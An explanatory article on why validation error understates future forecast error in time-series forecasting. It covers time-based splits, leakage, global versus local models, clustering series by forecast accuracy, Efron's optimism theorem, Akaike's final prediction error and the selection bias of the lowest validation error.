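# Why validation error understates future forecast error, and what a final test segment corrects

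## Training, validation and test periods in forecasting

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or the daily level of a river. Forecasting a series means computing its future values from known ones. Because future values are not yet available, forecasters judge a method on past data. They set some known values aside, forecast them, and measure how far the forecasts are from the actual values. Validation error is the error measured this way while comparing candidate methods. Many forecasters then quote the chosen method's validation error as the accuracy users should expect, but it tends to understate the error of future forecasts. The usual remedy is to test the chosen method on a further segment at the end of the series, which the forecaster leaves unused until every decision is final.

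### Origin, horizon and error

The forecast origin is the last moment whose data a forecast may use. The horizon, written *h*, is the number of steps ahead that the forecast reaches. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, writes the forecast from origin *n* for the value *h* steps later as $\hat{x}_n(h)$, and defines the forecast error as the value that later occurred minus the forecast:

$$e_n(h) = x_{n+h} - \hat{x}_n(h)$$

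The notation includes both origin and horizon because an error is hard to interpret without them. For example, predicting December's sales in November is much easier than predicting them in June. A one-step error is the error of a forecast for the next observation when all earlier true values are known.

To condense many errors into one number, forecasters often take the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors regardless of sign. For *m* forecasts with errors $e_1, \dots, e_m$,

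$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |e_i|$$

The MAE is in the units of the series. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, note that an MAE of 10 is presumably quite good for a series with an average value of 1000 and very bad for one with an average of 1. An MAE over many series therefore mostly reflects those with the largest values, unless the forecaster rescales all the series first.

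No forecasting method can reduce the MAE on a noisy series to zero. Chatfield's standard example is a process in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before, plus a random shock: $X_t = \alpha X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$. Even a forecast that uses the exact α misses the next value by the size of the shock. The noise floor is the error that remains when the true coefficients are known. If the shocks are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the noise floor for one-step forecasts is an MAE of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8σ.

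### Twelve months in three parts

Suppose a shop has a year of bicycle sales, and the forecaster cuts the year like this:

| Period | Months | Bicycles sold |
|---|---|---|
| Training | January to June | 20, 23, 22, 27, 26, 30 |
| Validation | July to September | 31, 34, 35 |
| Test | October to December | 34, 38, 37 |

The first of two candidate methods repeats the latest known value. The second adds a constant monthly rise to that value. The forecaster estimates this constant from the training period, which is the set of observations used to estimate a model's coefficients. Sales rose from 20 to 30 in five monthly steps during this period, so the constant is 2.

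The forecaster uses the validation period to compare candidate methods. At the end of June, the forecaster predicts July. Once July's true figure is known, the forecaster predicts August, and then September in the same way. The method with the constant rise gives 32, 33 and 36, with errors of −1, 1 and −1 and an MAE of 1.0. Repeating the latest value gives 30, 31 and 34, with errors of 1, 3 and 1 and an MAE of 1.67, so the constant rise does better. Hewamalage and colleagues call this arrangement, in which the origin moves forward through the data, a rolling origin. With a fixed origin, all forecasts start from the same moment.

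The test segment is the last *h* observations of each series, here three, which the forecaster holds back until every choice has been made. From a fixed origin in September, the winning method predicts 37, 39 and 41, each time adding 2 to its previous prediction (a recursive forecast). The errors are −3, −1 and −4, so the MAE is 2.67. A shop that had planned its stock around the validation figure of 1.0 would have underestimated the forecast error. The rejected method would have scored 2.0 on the same test segment.

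These numbers are invented, and three months are too few to prove anything about either method. The example does show that validation and test errors measure different things. The validation error of 1.0 is for forecasts one month ahead in the months used to choose the method, while the test error of 2.67 is for forecasts up to three months ahead in months not used for that choice. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) recommends the same division for any search over many configurations, with an inner layer of data for selection and a strictly later outer segment, untouched by any selection, for confirmation.

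Training and validation periods can overlap. A forecaster with a short series may estimate the coefficients and compare the candidate models on some or all of the same months, which saves data but makes the validation error a less independent check.

### Why forecasters cut by time

In many other prediction problems, analysts divide their observations at random, commonly using *k*-fold cross-validation. They split the observations into *k* parts, then evaluate the model on each part after fitting it to the others.

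Shuffling the bicycle sales could put August in the evaluation part and leave July and September in the training part. August could then be estimated from the months on either side, but a forecaster in July would not have September's figure. The problem is worse if the forecaster first turns the series into rows, each containing past values and the next value. August's 34 is then the value to predict in one row and an input in the row for September, so it stays in the data even if the August row is removed. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes this as a common form of leakage in forecasting. For a final test, leakage is any route by which information from the test segment reaches the fitting or choosing of a model. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for detecting leakage, gives the general rule that an evaluation is meaningful only when the split matches the prediction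 task.

Splitting the data by time does not stop all future information from leaking into the forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues showed this on a simulated random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus noise, so that repeating the last value is the best forecast in theory. They separated the series into slow and fast components and forecast each one 20 steps ahead from 50 origins. When they recomputed the components at each origin from past data only, the root mean squared error, which weights large errors more heavily than the MAE does, was 5.65, against 3.46 for repeating the last value. When they computed the components once from the whole series, the error fell to 3.12. The improvement over repeating the last value was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067), but the drop from 5.65 to 3.12 is hard to explain except by future information leaking in through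 the slow components.

Shuffled cross-validation sometimes understates error only slightly. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) reports a normalised error of 11.02% for one tree-based model under shuffled 10-fold cross-validation, and between 11.61% and 11.69% under three schemes that respected time, a relative difference of about 6%. The gap appeared mainly when the inputs included lagged and daily features, which neighbouring hours share. With weather inputs alone, all four schemes agreed to within 0.25 percentage points.

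Hewamalage and colleagues report work by Bergmeir and others showing that random cross-validation, which shuffles the data, can be valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own past values alone. The series must be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time, and the model must capture its structure well enough to leave no correlation between successive errors. They prefer shuffling for short series, where splitting by time leaves little data for fitting. A model too simple for its series fails the second condition, and shuffled validation then understates its error. Since a forecaster seldom knows beforehand that both conditions hold, splitting by time is the safer default, although it leaves less data for fitting.

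### One regression for many series

A retailer has thousands of product time series, many of them short, and has to decide whether to treat them one by one. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, distinguish two approaches. A local method takes a single series and returns a forecasting function for that series. A global method takes the whole set and returns one function that forecasts every series in it. The resulting models are also called local and global.

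Fitting a global model by pooling is simple in practice. The forecaster picks a number of lags, *l*, the number of past values that the model uses as inputs. Each series then becomes a list of rows, each holding *l* consecutive values and the value that came next. With two lags, the six training months of bicycle sales yield four rows. A second product with sales of 8, 9, 11, 10, 12 and 13 yields four more, and the forecaster stacks them all in one table:

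| Series | Two months before | One month before | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 20 | 23 | 22 |
| Bicycles | 23 | 22 | 27 |
| Bicycles | 22 | 27 | 26 |
| Bicycles | 27 | 26 | 30 |
| Second product | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Second product | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Second product | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Second product | 10 | 12 | 13 |

One regression, fitted to all eight rows, then estimates the coefficients of

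$$x_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{t-1} + \beta_2 x_{t-2} + \text{error}$$

The first column is only for the reader. The regression does not use it, so two series with the same last two values get the same forecast.

Pooling series gives a model more rows to fit. A single series of length *T* gives *T* − *l* rows, so a local model of the bicycles would estimate three coefficients from four rows and closely fit the random variation in those months. A hundred such series give 400 rows for the same three coefficients. Montero-Manso and Hyndman identify small sample size as the main weakness of the local approach, since even basic models overfit a single short series.

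Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that, in principle, a single function that reads each series in full can forecast many different series. Because different series are different inputs, the function can give each one the same forecast its own local model would have given. This guarantee does not hold when the function reads only the last *l* values, because two series may share those values and differ earlier. Montero-Manso and Hyndman therefore advise giving global models a longer memory than local ones. The proof shows that a suitable function exists, but it does not show that a regression on a finite table will find it.

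A forecaster can compromise between one model per series and one model for all series by dividing the series into *K* groups and fitting one global model to each. In *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models*, López-Oriona, Montero-Manso and Vilar (2025) sort series into groups by forecast error. They also recommend choosing *K* by the accuracy of the resulting forecasts, so errors on past periods determine the models, the membership of the groups and the number of groups.

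### What "too low" means

Validation error understates future error on average over all the data sets that the same process could have produced. If a forecaster ran the same procedure of fitting and choosing on each data set, the method chosen would on average have a lower error on the validation period than on periods that played no part in the procedure. In any one data set, the difference can go the other way. If the bicycle shop had sold 37, 40 and 41 in the last three months, the winning method's test MAE would have been 0.33, a third of its validation MAE.

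Validation error is also often higher than the true error. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares ways of estimating the error of global models. Cross-validation that splits the data by time came closest to the true error, and its estimates were too low about one time in three (a rate of 0.324). Validation error can be too high because a model often has fewer observations to learn from during validation than the final model does. Validation error may still be too low on average, since the rate ignores the size of each gap and a few large underestimates can outweigh many small overestimates. But the result does show that validation error does not understate the true error for every data set.

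Four things can open the gap:

- **Fitting.** The coefficients may come from the same observations on which the forecaster measures the error.
- **Choosing.** The forecaster keeps the candidate with the lowest validation error and then quotes that same error.
- **Forecast distance.** Validation often concerns the next step only, while users need forecasts many steps ahead.
- **Change over time.** The process behind the series may behave differently after the data end.

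Fitting a model and choosing among models both produce what statisticians call optimism, which is the expected error on new observations minus the expected error on the observations used for fitting or choosing, for the same forecasting task. Forecasting further ahead changes the task, and conditions change over time. Both would widen the gap between the two errors even for a model that nobody had fitted or selected. Chatfield's 1998 explanation of why a model's errors vary more on new data than on the data used to build it includes all four factors.

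Forecasters have long known about the problem. Chatfield (2000), in *Time-series Forecasting*, listed ways to "improve" forecasts unfairly, and the lecture notes *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* repeat three of them. An analyst can fit the model to all the data, including the test set. Another way is to fit several models to the training set, choose the one that best predicts the test set, and present its predictions as if the test set had played no part in the choice. The third is to use the true later values of an explanatory variable, such as the actual December weather in a forecast of bicycle sales supposedly made in September. Economists call forecasts of this last kind ex-post forecasts and use them legitimately to study the effect of the variable, without claiming to have predicted anything. The lecture notes also advise keeping one more part of the series out of specification,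 estimation and selection. They call this final part the validation set and the data used to compare models the "testing set". Other sources use these names differently, so readers have to check what each name refers to.

Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, warned against using fit to past data to select the most accurate time-series model, and listed this among the principles forecasters might find surprising. In the 2023 preprint of their clustering paper, López-Oriona and colleagues write that the average error their method uses to form groups is "likely to underestimate" the error on future periods.

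## How one method uses the same periods to group series and judge models

The average error that López-Oriona, Montero-Manso and Vilar warn about in *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* results from how they form groups. Other researchers had formed the groups first and fitted the models afterwards. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020), for example, describes a method by Bandara and others that clusters series by similarity and then trains a separate global model on each cluster. But series that look alike do not always need the same forecasting model, so López-Oriona and colleagues instead group series that a single model forecasts well. The winner of the M4 forecasting competition had already done something similar, training several global models at once and making each more likely to train on the series it forecast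 better than the others did.

### From random groups to final models

The forecaster fixes the number of lags *l* and the number of groups *K*, and marks out a training period and a validation period in each series. Algorithm 1 of the preprint then has these steps:

1. Put the series into *K* groups at random.
2. Fit one global model to the training periods of the series in each group.
3. Forecast the validation period of every series with each of the *K* models, and move the series to the group whose model has the lowest MAE.
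4. Refit the models to the new groups and return to step 3. Stop when no series changes group.
5. Fit each group's model one last time, to the training and validation periods together, and use it to forecast the future.

The assignment rule in step 3 treats forecast error as a distance between a series and a model. Let series *i* have validation values $v_{i,1}, \dots, v_{i,s_i}$, and let $\hat{v}^{(k)}_{i,j}$ be the forecast of $v_{i,j}$ from the model of group *k*. The distance is the MAE

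$$d(i,k) = \frac{1}{s_i}\sum_{j=1}^{s_i}\left|v_{i,j} - \hat{v}^{(k)}_{i,j}\right|$$

and the series goes to the group $c_i$ for which $d(i,k)$ is smallest. The algorithm never compares two series directly. They end up together only because the same model forecasts both of them better than any other model does.

The quantity that the algorithm tries to make small is the sum of these distances over all *n* series, each measured to the model of its own group:

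$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d(i, c_i)$$

Suppose the bicycle shop sells four products and has fitted two models, with these invented validation MAEs:

| Product | Model A | Model B | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 2.1 | 1.6 | B |
| Helmets | 0.9 | 1.4 | A |
| Locks | 1.2 | 1.1 | B |
| Pumps | 0.8 | 1.3 | A |

Here *J* is 1.6 + 0.9 + 1.1 + 0.8 = 4.4. The forecaster now refits model A to helmets and pumps and model B to bicycles and locks. That changes all eight errors, so some product may have a lower error under the other group's model.

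The loop resembles *k*-means, a standard clustering method that alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. Neither step of *k*-means can raise its objective, but in Algorithm 1 this is true only of the reassignment. Refitting can raise a group's validation MAE, and therefore *J*, because an ordinary regression minimises squared errors over the training rows.

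Validation errors affect the result at several points. In each round, they determine which group each series joins. The loop ends when no series has a lower validation error in another group. Different random starting groups can lead to different final groups, so López-Oriona and colleagues ran the algorithm from five random starts and kept the run with the lowest *J*.

### Why J/n reads like an accuracy figure

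Dividing *J* by the number of series gives the average validation MAE, 1.1 in the example. The figure covers every series and comes from comparing forecasts with known values, so a shop manager would probably expect the same error next quarter.

Neither model has an average error as low as 1.1. Over the four products, model A averages 1.25 and model B 1.35. The lower figure comes from taking the smaller error in each row. Right after step 3,

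$$\frac{J}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_k d(i,k) \;\le\; \min_k \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(i,k)$$

so *J*/*n* can never exceed the average error of the best single model among the *K*. This inequality holds for any table of numbers, even a table of random ones.

Some of the reduction may well last. If bicycle sales really follow a different pattern from helmet sales, model B will keep forecasting them better. The gain on locks is more doubtful, because a margin of 0.1 over a few months could easily be chance, and model A might do better next quarter. *J*/*n* includes both gains in full.

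López-Oriona and colleagues warn about *J*/*n* in Remark 2, next to the algorithm, and again in their conclusions. In slides from September 2022, they had written more bluntly that without a test set the prediction error "would be underestimated". Their remedy is to keep a test segment out of the whole algorithm.

The abstract of the 2025 journal version of *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* omits the warning. It calls the problem of choosing *K* by predictive accuracy "completely solved", but does not specify the periods on which to measure that accuracy, and the chosen *K* depends on those periods. *J*/*n* tends to fall as *K* grows, since each extra model gives every series another chance of a low error. A forecaster who chose *K* by *J*/*n* would therefore tend to choose too many groups.

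### Validation periods inside the training periods

In their main experiments, López-Oriona and colleagues placed the validation period inside the training period. They call the resulting measure the in-sample MAE in their 2022 slides, and used it for simulated series and for business and economic series from the M1 forecasting competition. They also tried a variant with a separate validation period.

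With the overlap, *J*/*n* is the average size of the errors that remain after fitting the regressions to those same values. The validation observations therefore influence the coefficients in step 2 as well as the groups in step 3. The last refit changes nothing, because the models have already used all the validation data.

In-sample errors can still be a good guide to which series belong together. In the simulation on the slides, López-Oriona and colleagues generated series from three processes in which each value depends on the previous four. They measured how well the algorithm recovered the three groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups. With 50 series of length 50 from each process, the index averaged 0.981, compared with 0.331 when the same series were clustered by the coefficients of local models. With five series of length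 20 from each process, the algorithm's score fell to 0.352, so many series were in the wrong group. Once the loop has stopped, every series is in the group with the lowest error for it, even if that group is wrong, so a low *J* does not show that the groups are correct.

One of the preprint's real-data examples uses hourly pedestrian counts from Melbourne's Chinatown. López-Oriona and colleagues treated each of 363 days as a series of 24 values, each labelled weekday or weekend. They held back the last five hours of every day and fitted the models to hours 1 to 19. With *l* = 10, a model needs ten earlier values before it can predict, so the validation period ran from hour 11 to hour 19. They therefore assigned each day to a group using nine errors per model.

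A linear regression with ten lags and a constant has eleven coefficients, too many to determine from one day's nine rows, but pooling the 363 days gives 3,267 rows.

Over the five held-back hours, the MAE fell 31%, from 535.08 with one group to 370.42 with two. Neither fitting the models nor forming the groups used these hours, so minimising *J* cannot by itself explain the improvement. It is good evidence that two models suit these days better than one.

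The setting was favourable, however. López-Oriona and colleagues chose ten lags because the resulting groups matched the known labels best, which a forecaster with unlabelled series could not do. They also held back the end of each day rather than the last days in the collection, so the model that forecasts a given evening has also learned from the daytime hours of later days. The 370.42 therefore estimates the error in completing a day when other days from the same collection are available. The error for days after the whole collection could be different.

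### A successor with three separate parts

Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, also group series by validation error but remove the overlap. They use multivariate series, which record many quantities at once, from road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. One data set has 180 days of traffic speeds from 325 sensors, and the other has 440 days of lane occupancy from 963 sensors. Each day again counts as one series.

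The method splits each day into training, validation and test parts, in that order. It uses only the training parts to calculate the averages that fill in missing values and the standard deviations used for rescaling. But because every day is split, as in the Chinatown example, the models still learn from days later than the one they forecast.

Ma and colleagues first fit one pooled model, a small neural network, to the training parts of all series. Each group's model starts from the pooled model, with a penalty for moving far from it. They then alternate as before between fitting the group models on the training parts and moving each series to the model with the lowest validation loss. They use the Huber loss instead of the MAE. It squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, so one faulty sensor reading has less influence than it would under a squared loss.

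Their main addition is a fallback rule. Once the groups have settled, they compute the average one-step validation loss of each group's members twice, first under the group's own model ($L_k^{\text{clus}}$) and then under the pooled model ($L_k^{\text{glob}}$). If

$$L_k^{\text{clus}} > L_k^{\text{glob}}$$

they forecast all members of group *k* with the pooled model. The pooled model is a sensible default for these data. On the occupancy data its one-step test MAE was 17.74, against 40.34 for a separate model for each day, after multiplying the rescaled errors by 100.

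The fallback decisions are then final. Ma and colleagues refit the models on the training and validation parts together and use the test part only to measure the result. They report test errors for every number of groups from two to nine but choose the number by validation loss.

Ma and colleagues write that separating estimation on the training part from decisions on the validation part "avoids optimistic bias". The test figure does avoid this bias, but only because it comes from a third part of the data that had no role in any decision. The validation loss avoids it only partly. The separation keeps the validation values out of the coefficients during the search, but they still choose the groups, the number of groups, the random start and the fallback by comparing validation losses, so the loss of the final choice results from a long minimisation.

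Their own results show part of this minimisation. They ran five random starts for each of the eight values of *K*, or 40 runs. On the speed data, the five runs with seven groups had an average validation loss of 4.02, again multiplied by 100. The run they kept had a loss of 3.88, the lowest of all 40. Some starts probably lead to better groups, so part of that difference may be real, but we can't tell how much from the validation losses. After a small penalty for each extra group, seven groups and three groups almost tied, at 4.08 and 4.09.

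The fallback rule uses the same validation losses, which favours the group models. The method assigns each series to the group whose model has the lowest validation loss for it, but makes no such selection for the pooled model. On the occupancy data with seven groups, no series fell back to the pooled model, compared with 86% when Ma and colleagues formed seven groups at random. They take the low fallback rate as a sign that their groups benefit from having their own models, but part of the difference comes from how they assigned the series.

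The test errors are better evidence, and they show large improvements. With seven groups, the mean squared error on the speed data was 18.12% lower than the pooled model's one step ahead and 23.75% lower six steps ahead. On the occupancy data, the reductions were 16.55% and 24.95%, and 98% of the series improved one step ahead.

With three groups on the occupancy data, the fallback rule did not prevent a loss of accuracy six steps ahead. No series fell back, and the test error at that horizon was 11.69% higher than the pooled model's, although it was 8.65% lower one step ahead. The rule compares only one-step losses, so it could not have detected this directly. Ma and colleagues did not select three groups, and they acknowledge that training for one-step forecasts may not always suit longer horizons.

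## Why a model looks better on the periods it was fitted to

A model's errors on its training data understate its future forecast errors on average, however carefully the forecaster fits it. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes*, traces this warning to Larson in 1931. López-Oriona and colleagues measured the validation errors in their main experiments on training data.

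Suppose the bicycle shop's model forecasts every month as the average of four past months, and chance alone added four sales in one of those months. The extra sales raise the average by one, so the model misses that month by three instead of four. Every later forecast is also one too high, because the extra sales will not recur. Fitting the noise therefore reduces the model's error on an old month but increases its error on new ones.

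### The covariance formula

The size of this effect has an exact formula for squared errors. Let $y_i$ be the observed value in row *i* of the training table and $\hat{y}_i$ the value that the fitted model gives for it. Now imagine observing the same row again, with the same inputs but fresh noise, and call the new value $y_i^*$. The expected squared error on the new value minus that on the old one is

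$$E(y_i^* - \hat{y}_i)^2 - E(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 = 2E[y_i\hat{y}_i] - 2E[y_i^*\hat{y}_i] = 2\,\text{Cov}(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

The squared terms cancel because $y_i$ and $y_i^*$ have the same distribution. The last step holds because the model never saw the fresh noise, so $y_i^*$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are independent. Averaging over all *n* rows gives

$$\text{expected optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Cov}(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

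The covariance measures how closely a fitted value follows the noise in its own observation. If the forecaster fixed the model before seeing the data, every covariance is zero and there is no optimism. In *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) call this relation between covariance and optimism Efron's optimism theorem, after the statistician Bradley Efron, and note that it holds for any fitting method.

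For a linear regression the sum is easy to work out. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the observed values. If the noise has variance σ² and is independent from row to row, the covariance in row *i* is σ² times the weight that the fitted value gives to its own observation. In a regression with *p* coefficients these weights add up to *p*, whatever the inputs are, so

$$\text{expected optimism} = \frac{2p}{n}\sigma^2$$

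If the model has the right form, half of this gap arises because the expected training error is below the noise variance $\sigma^2$, and half because the expected error on new values is above it. The expected training error is $\sigma^2(1 - p/n)$ because the coefficients were fitted partly to the noise. That also makes the coefficients slightly wrong, so the expected error on new values is $\sigma^2(1 + p/n)$. The shop's average has one coefficient fitted to four rows, so its expected errors are $0.75\sigma^2$ and $1.25\sigma^2$.

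A model of the wrong form has larger errors, but the gap between its training error and its error on new values at the same inputs is no larger. Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, split both errors into noise, bias and variance. The bias term is the same in both, so it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. A straight line fitted to a strongly curved relationship therefore has a high training error, but its error on new values at those inputs is only slightly different.

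### One series or twenty

Take a monthly series with noise variance 1 and a regression on the previous 12 months. With the constant, the model has 13 coefficients. A series of 76 months leaves 64 usable rows. Now suppose the forecaster has 20 such series, all from the same process but with independent noise, and either pools them or fits a local model to each:

| | One series | 20 series, one global model | 20 series, 20 local models |
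|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 64 | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Coefficients | 13 | 13 | 260 |
| Expected training error | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Expected error on new values | 1.20 | 1.01 | 1.20 |

The model fitted to a single series has a training error a third below its error on new values. Fitting one pooled model to all 20 series shrinks the difference from 0.41 to 0.02, because there are 20 times as many rows for estimating the same 13 coefficients. Fitting a separate model to each series doesn't shrink the difference, because each extra series adds another 13 coefficients to estimate.

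These are squared errors, but the grouping method uses the MAE. If the errors are normally distributed, the single series has an MAE of roughly 0.71 on the training rows and 0.88 on new values, compared with 0.80 from noise alone.

The figure of 1.20 is itself slightly too low for forecasting, since it assumes that the same inputs come round again. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) singles this out as the assumption that most realistic prediction problems violate. In the bicycle data, future months will follow sequences of sales that the shop has not had before, and errors in the coefficients matter more for unusual inputs. For normally distributed inputs drawn afresh, Patil and colleagues give an expected optimism of

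$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{p}{n} + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

This raises the new-data error for the single series from 1.20 to 1.26. For the pooled series it is still 1.01.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman reach a similar conclusion about pooling without assuming a linear model. They use a general bound from machine learning for errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a forecaster picks one function from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ after seeing *n* independent rows, then with probability at least 1 − δ

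$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$E_{\text{in}}$ is the average error on those rows, $E_{\text{out}}$ is the expected error on new ones, and $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of functions in the set. Suppose each of the 13 coefficients can take 1,000 values and δ is 0.05. The square root is then 0.85 for 64 rows and 0.19 for 1,280. Because the error lies between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.85 guarantees almost nothing. The bound is much looser than the covariance formula because it has to hold for the worst possible distribution of errors. It also assumes independent rows, which a time series does not have, so it is better used to guide design than to correct a reported error.

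Pooling helps less when the series move together. Twenty identical copies of one series would give the same coefficients as a single copy, and the training error would stay at 0.80. Real product series fall between identical and independent. A rainy summer reduces sales of both bicycles and helmets, for example, so the 1,280 rows contain less information than 1,280 independent rows would. Grouping also reduces the benefit of pooling. If the 20 series are divided into five groups of four, each model has 256 rows, and the expected errors become 0.95 and 1.05. For a linear model and groups of reasonable size, though, fitting explains very little of the gap between validation and future error.

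### Akaike's correction for autoregressions

In an autoregression, the inputs in one row are the outputs of earlier rows. The derivation above treats the inputs as fixed while the noise changes, which is impossible here. In 1969 the statistician Akaike, in *Fitting Autoregressive Models for Prediction*, gave a version for this case. He defined the final prediction error (FPE) as the expected squared error when a model fitted to one series makes one-step forecasts of another, independent series from the same process. For long series with *l* lags and a constant,

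$$\text{FPE} = \left(1 + \frac{l+1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

This is the linear formula again, with *p* = *l* + 1. The noise variance is unknown in practice, so Akaike estimated it from the mean squared training error *R*, multiplied by $n/(n-l-1)$ to put back what the coefficients had absorbed. Together the two steps give

$$\widehat{\text{FPE}} = \frac{n+l+1}{n-l-1}\,R$$

With 64 rows and 12 lags, the multiplier is 77/51, or 1.51, and it turns the expected training error of 0.80 into the expected error on new data of 1.20.

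Akaike intended the FPE mainly for choosing the number of lags. Adding lags never raises the least-squares training error on a fixed set of rows, so a forecaster who chose by *R* alone would always take the longest model. Akaike tried up to 44 lags on three real series of 511, 511 and 524 values, and the estimated FPE was lowest at 15, 13 and 5 lags. For the second series, the multiplier is 1.06 at 13 lags and 1.19 at 44, so the extra 31 lags would have lowered the estimated FPE only if they had cut the training error by more than a tenth.

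The correction needs no held-back data, but it applies only to one-step forecasts of a process that does not change. It also requires a count of the coefficients, and many modern forecasting models have no useful count.

### Models that reproduce their training data

A decision tree groups rows by their inputs, for example by whether last month's sales were above 30, and predicts the average outcome in each group. If it keeps splitting until every row is alone, it reproduces each training value exactly. Every covariance in the formula then equals σ², so the expected optimism is 2σ² for any number of rows. With noise variance 1, the training error is 0 and the expected error on fresh values at the same inputs is 2, whether the table has 64 rows or 1,280.

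A random forest averages many such trees, each fitted to a random resample of the rows. On average, a given row is missing from about a third of the resamples, so the forest's training error usually stays above zero. The error can still be very close to zero, and Luan and colleagues list random forests among the methods that can fit their training data perfectly or nearly so.

Patil and colleagues explain that some models that fit noisy data exactly still predict well at new inputs, and that their error there can approach the noise variance as the number of rows grows. But in this example even the best of them would have an error of 1 on new data, despite a training error of 0. Training error cannot distinguish such a model from one that fits the data exactly but forecasts badly, because it is zero for both.

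In the grouping algorithm, such a model would affect the groups as well as make the reported error too low. If the validation period lies inside the training period, each group's forest was fitted to its own members' validation values and reproduces them almost exactly, while the other groups' forests have to predict them. Nearly every series would then have its lowest error in the group it was already in, and the algorithm would stop close to its random starting groups. Linear models have the same tendency to a much smaller degree, mostly in small groups, where each series has more influence on the coefficients.

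When the models are flexible, López-Oriona and colleagues therefore fit them to the earlier part of each series and group the series by the models' errors on a later part.

### What separate periods cost

Separation leaves fewer rows for estimating the coefficients and fewer errors for deciding where each series belongs. In *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models*, the simulations show the cost, because the true groups are known. López-Oriona and colleagues score the result with the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings by looking at every pair of series. The plain Rand index (RI) is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree, either by putting both series together or by keeping them apart. Random groups also agree on many pairs, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

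$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - E[\text{RI}]}{1 - E[\text{RI}]}$$

Suppose three processes have each generated five series, and the algorithm puts one of the 15 in the wrong group. That series is separated from the four it belongs with and grouped with five it doesn't belong with, so the algorithm's grouping matches the true one on 96 of the 105 pairs and the RI is 0.91. Random groups of the same sizes would agree on 59% of pairs on average, which gives an ARI of 0.79, about a fifth below the perfect score of 1.

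With series of 100 observations, separating the periods had these effects:

| Series per process | ARI, overlapping periods | ARI, separate periods | Test MAE, overlapping | Test MAE, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.933 | 0.744 | 1.185 | 1.237 |
| 50 | 0.986 | 0.876 | 1.147 | 1.165 |

Going by the example, a fall from 0.933 to 0.744 is like moving from one misplaced series in every three runs to slightly more than one in each run. These are averages, though, and a few badly failed runs among many good ones could produce the same figures. More series help, but 50 per process with separate periods still gave worse groups than five per process with overlapping periods.

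Forecast accuracy fell much less than grouping accuracy. The test MAE rose by 4.4% with five series per process and by 1.6% with 50. Series are probably put in the wrong group mostly when two models forecast them almost equally well, so using the wrong model adds little error.

For simple models, keeping the fitting and validation periods separate does more harm than good. A linear model with four lags and a constant, fitted to five series of 100 observations, has five coefficients and 480 rows. Its expected optimism from fitting is about 2% of the noise variance, or roughly 1% of the MAE, and overlapping periods give better groups and better forecasts. With a random forest, the forecaster has little choice but to keep the periods separate, because overlap would make the validation errors almost useless for grouping.

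Using a separate period for validation removes only the optimism that comes from fitting. The validation values still decide which group each series joins, and the lowest of several errors tends to be too low even when none of the models was fitted to those values. Corrections like Akaike's also remove only the optimism from fitting. *Excess Optimism* (Tibshirani and Rosset, 2016) shows, for several common methods, that even if an error estimate is right on average for each candidate, it is too low on average for the candidate a forecaster uses it to pick.

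## Why the lowest of several validation errors is too low

The lowest of several validation errors is too low on average because the forecaster picks it partly for its luck.

Suppose the bicycle shop has three models, each with a long-run average error of 1.0 bicycles a month. Over a short validation period, each model scores either 0.9 or 1.1, with equal chances and independently of the others. The lowest score is 1.1 only if all three models score 1.1, which happens one time in eight, so the lowest score averages 0.925. Seven times out of eight, the shop would report an error of 0.9, although the model it chose would still have a long-run error of 1.0.

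### The inequality behind the bias

For *M* candidates, let $\mu_k$ be the true error of candidate *k*, meaning its expected error on new periods of the same kind. Its validation error is

$$V_k = \mu_k + \text{noise}_k$$

where the noise averages zero. The lowest validation error cannot exceed the validation error of any particular candidate, so its expected value cannot exceed any candidate's true error, including the smallest. No choice can have a true error below the smallest one either. Together these give

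$$E\left[\min_k V_k\right] \;\le\; \min_k \mu_k \;\le\; E[\mu_{\text{chosen}}]$$

The left half follows from Jensen's inequality, because the minimum is a concave function and the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average. The two sides are equal only if the best candidate always has the lowest score.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) applies the same argument to business decisions such as choosing a portfolio. The decision that looks cheapest on past data usually costs more in future than it did on that data. The paper calls this the "Optimizer's Curse", a name taken from Smith and Winkler (2006).

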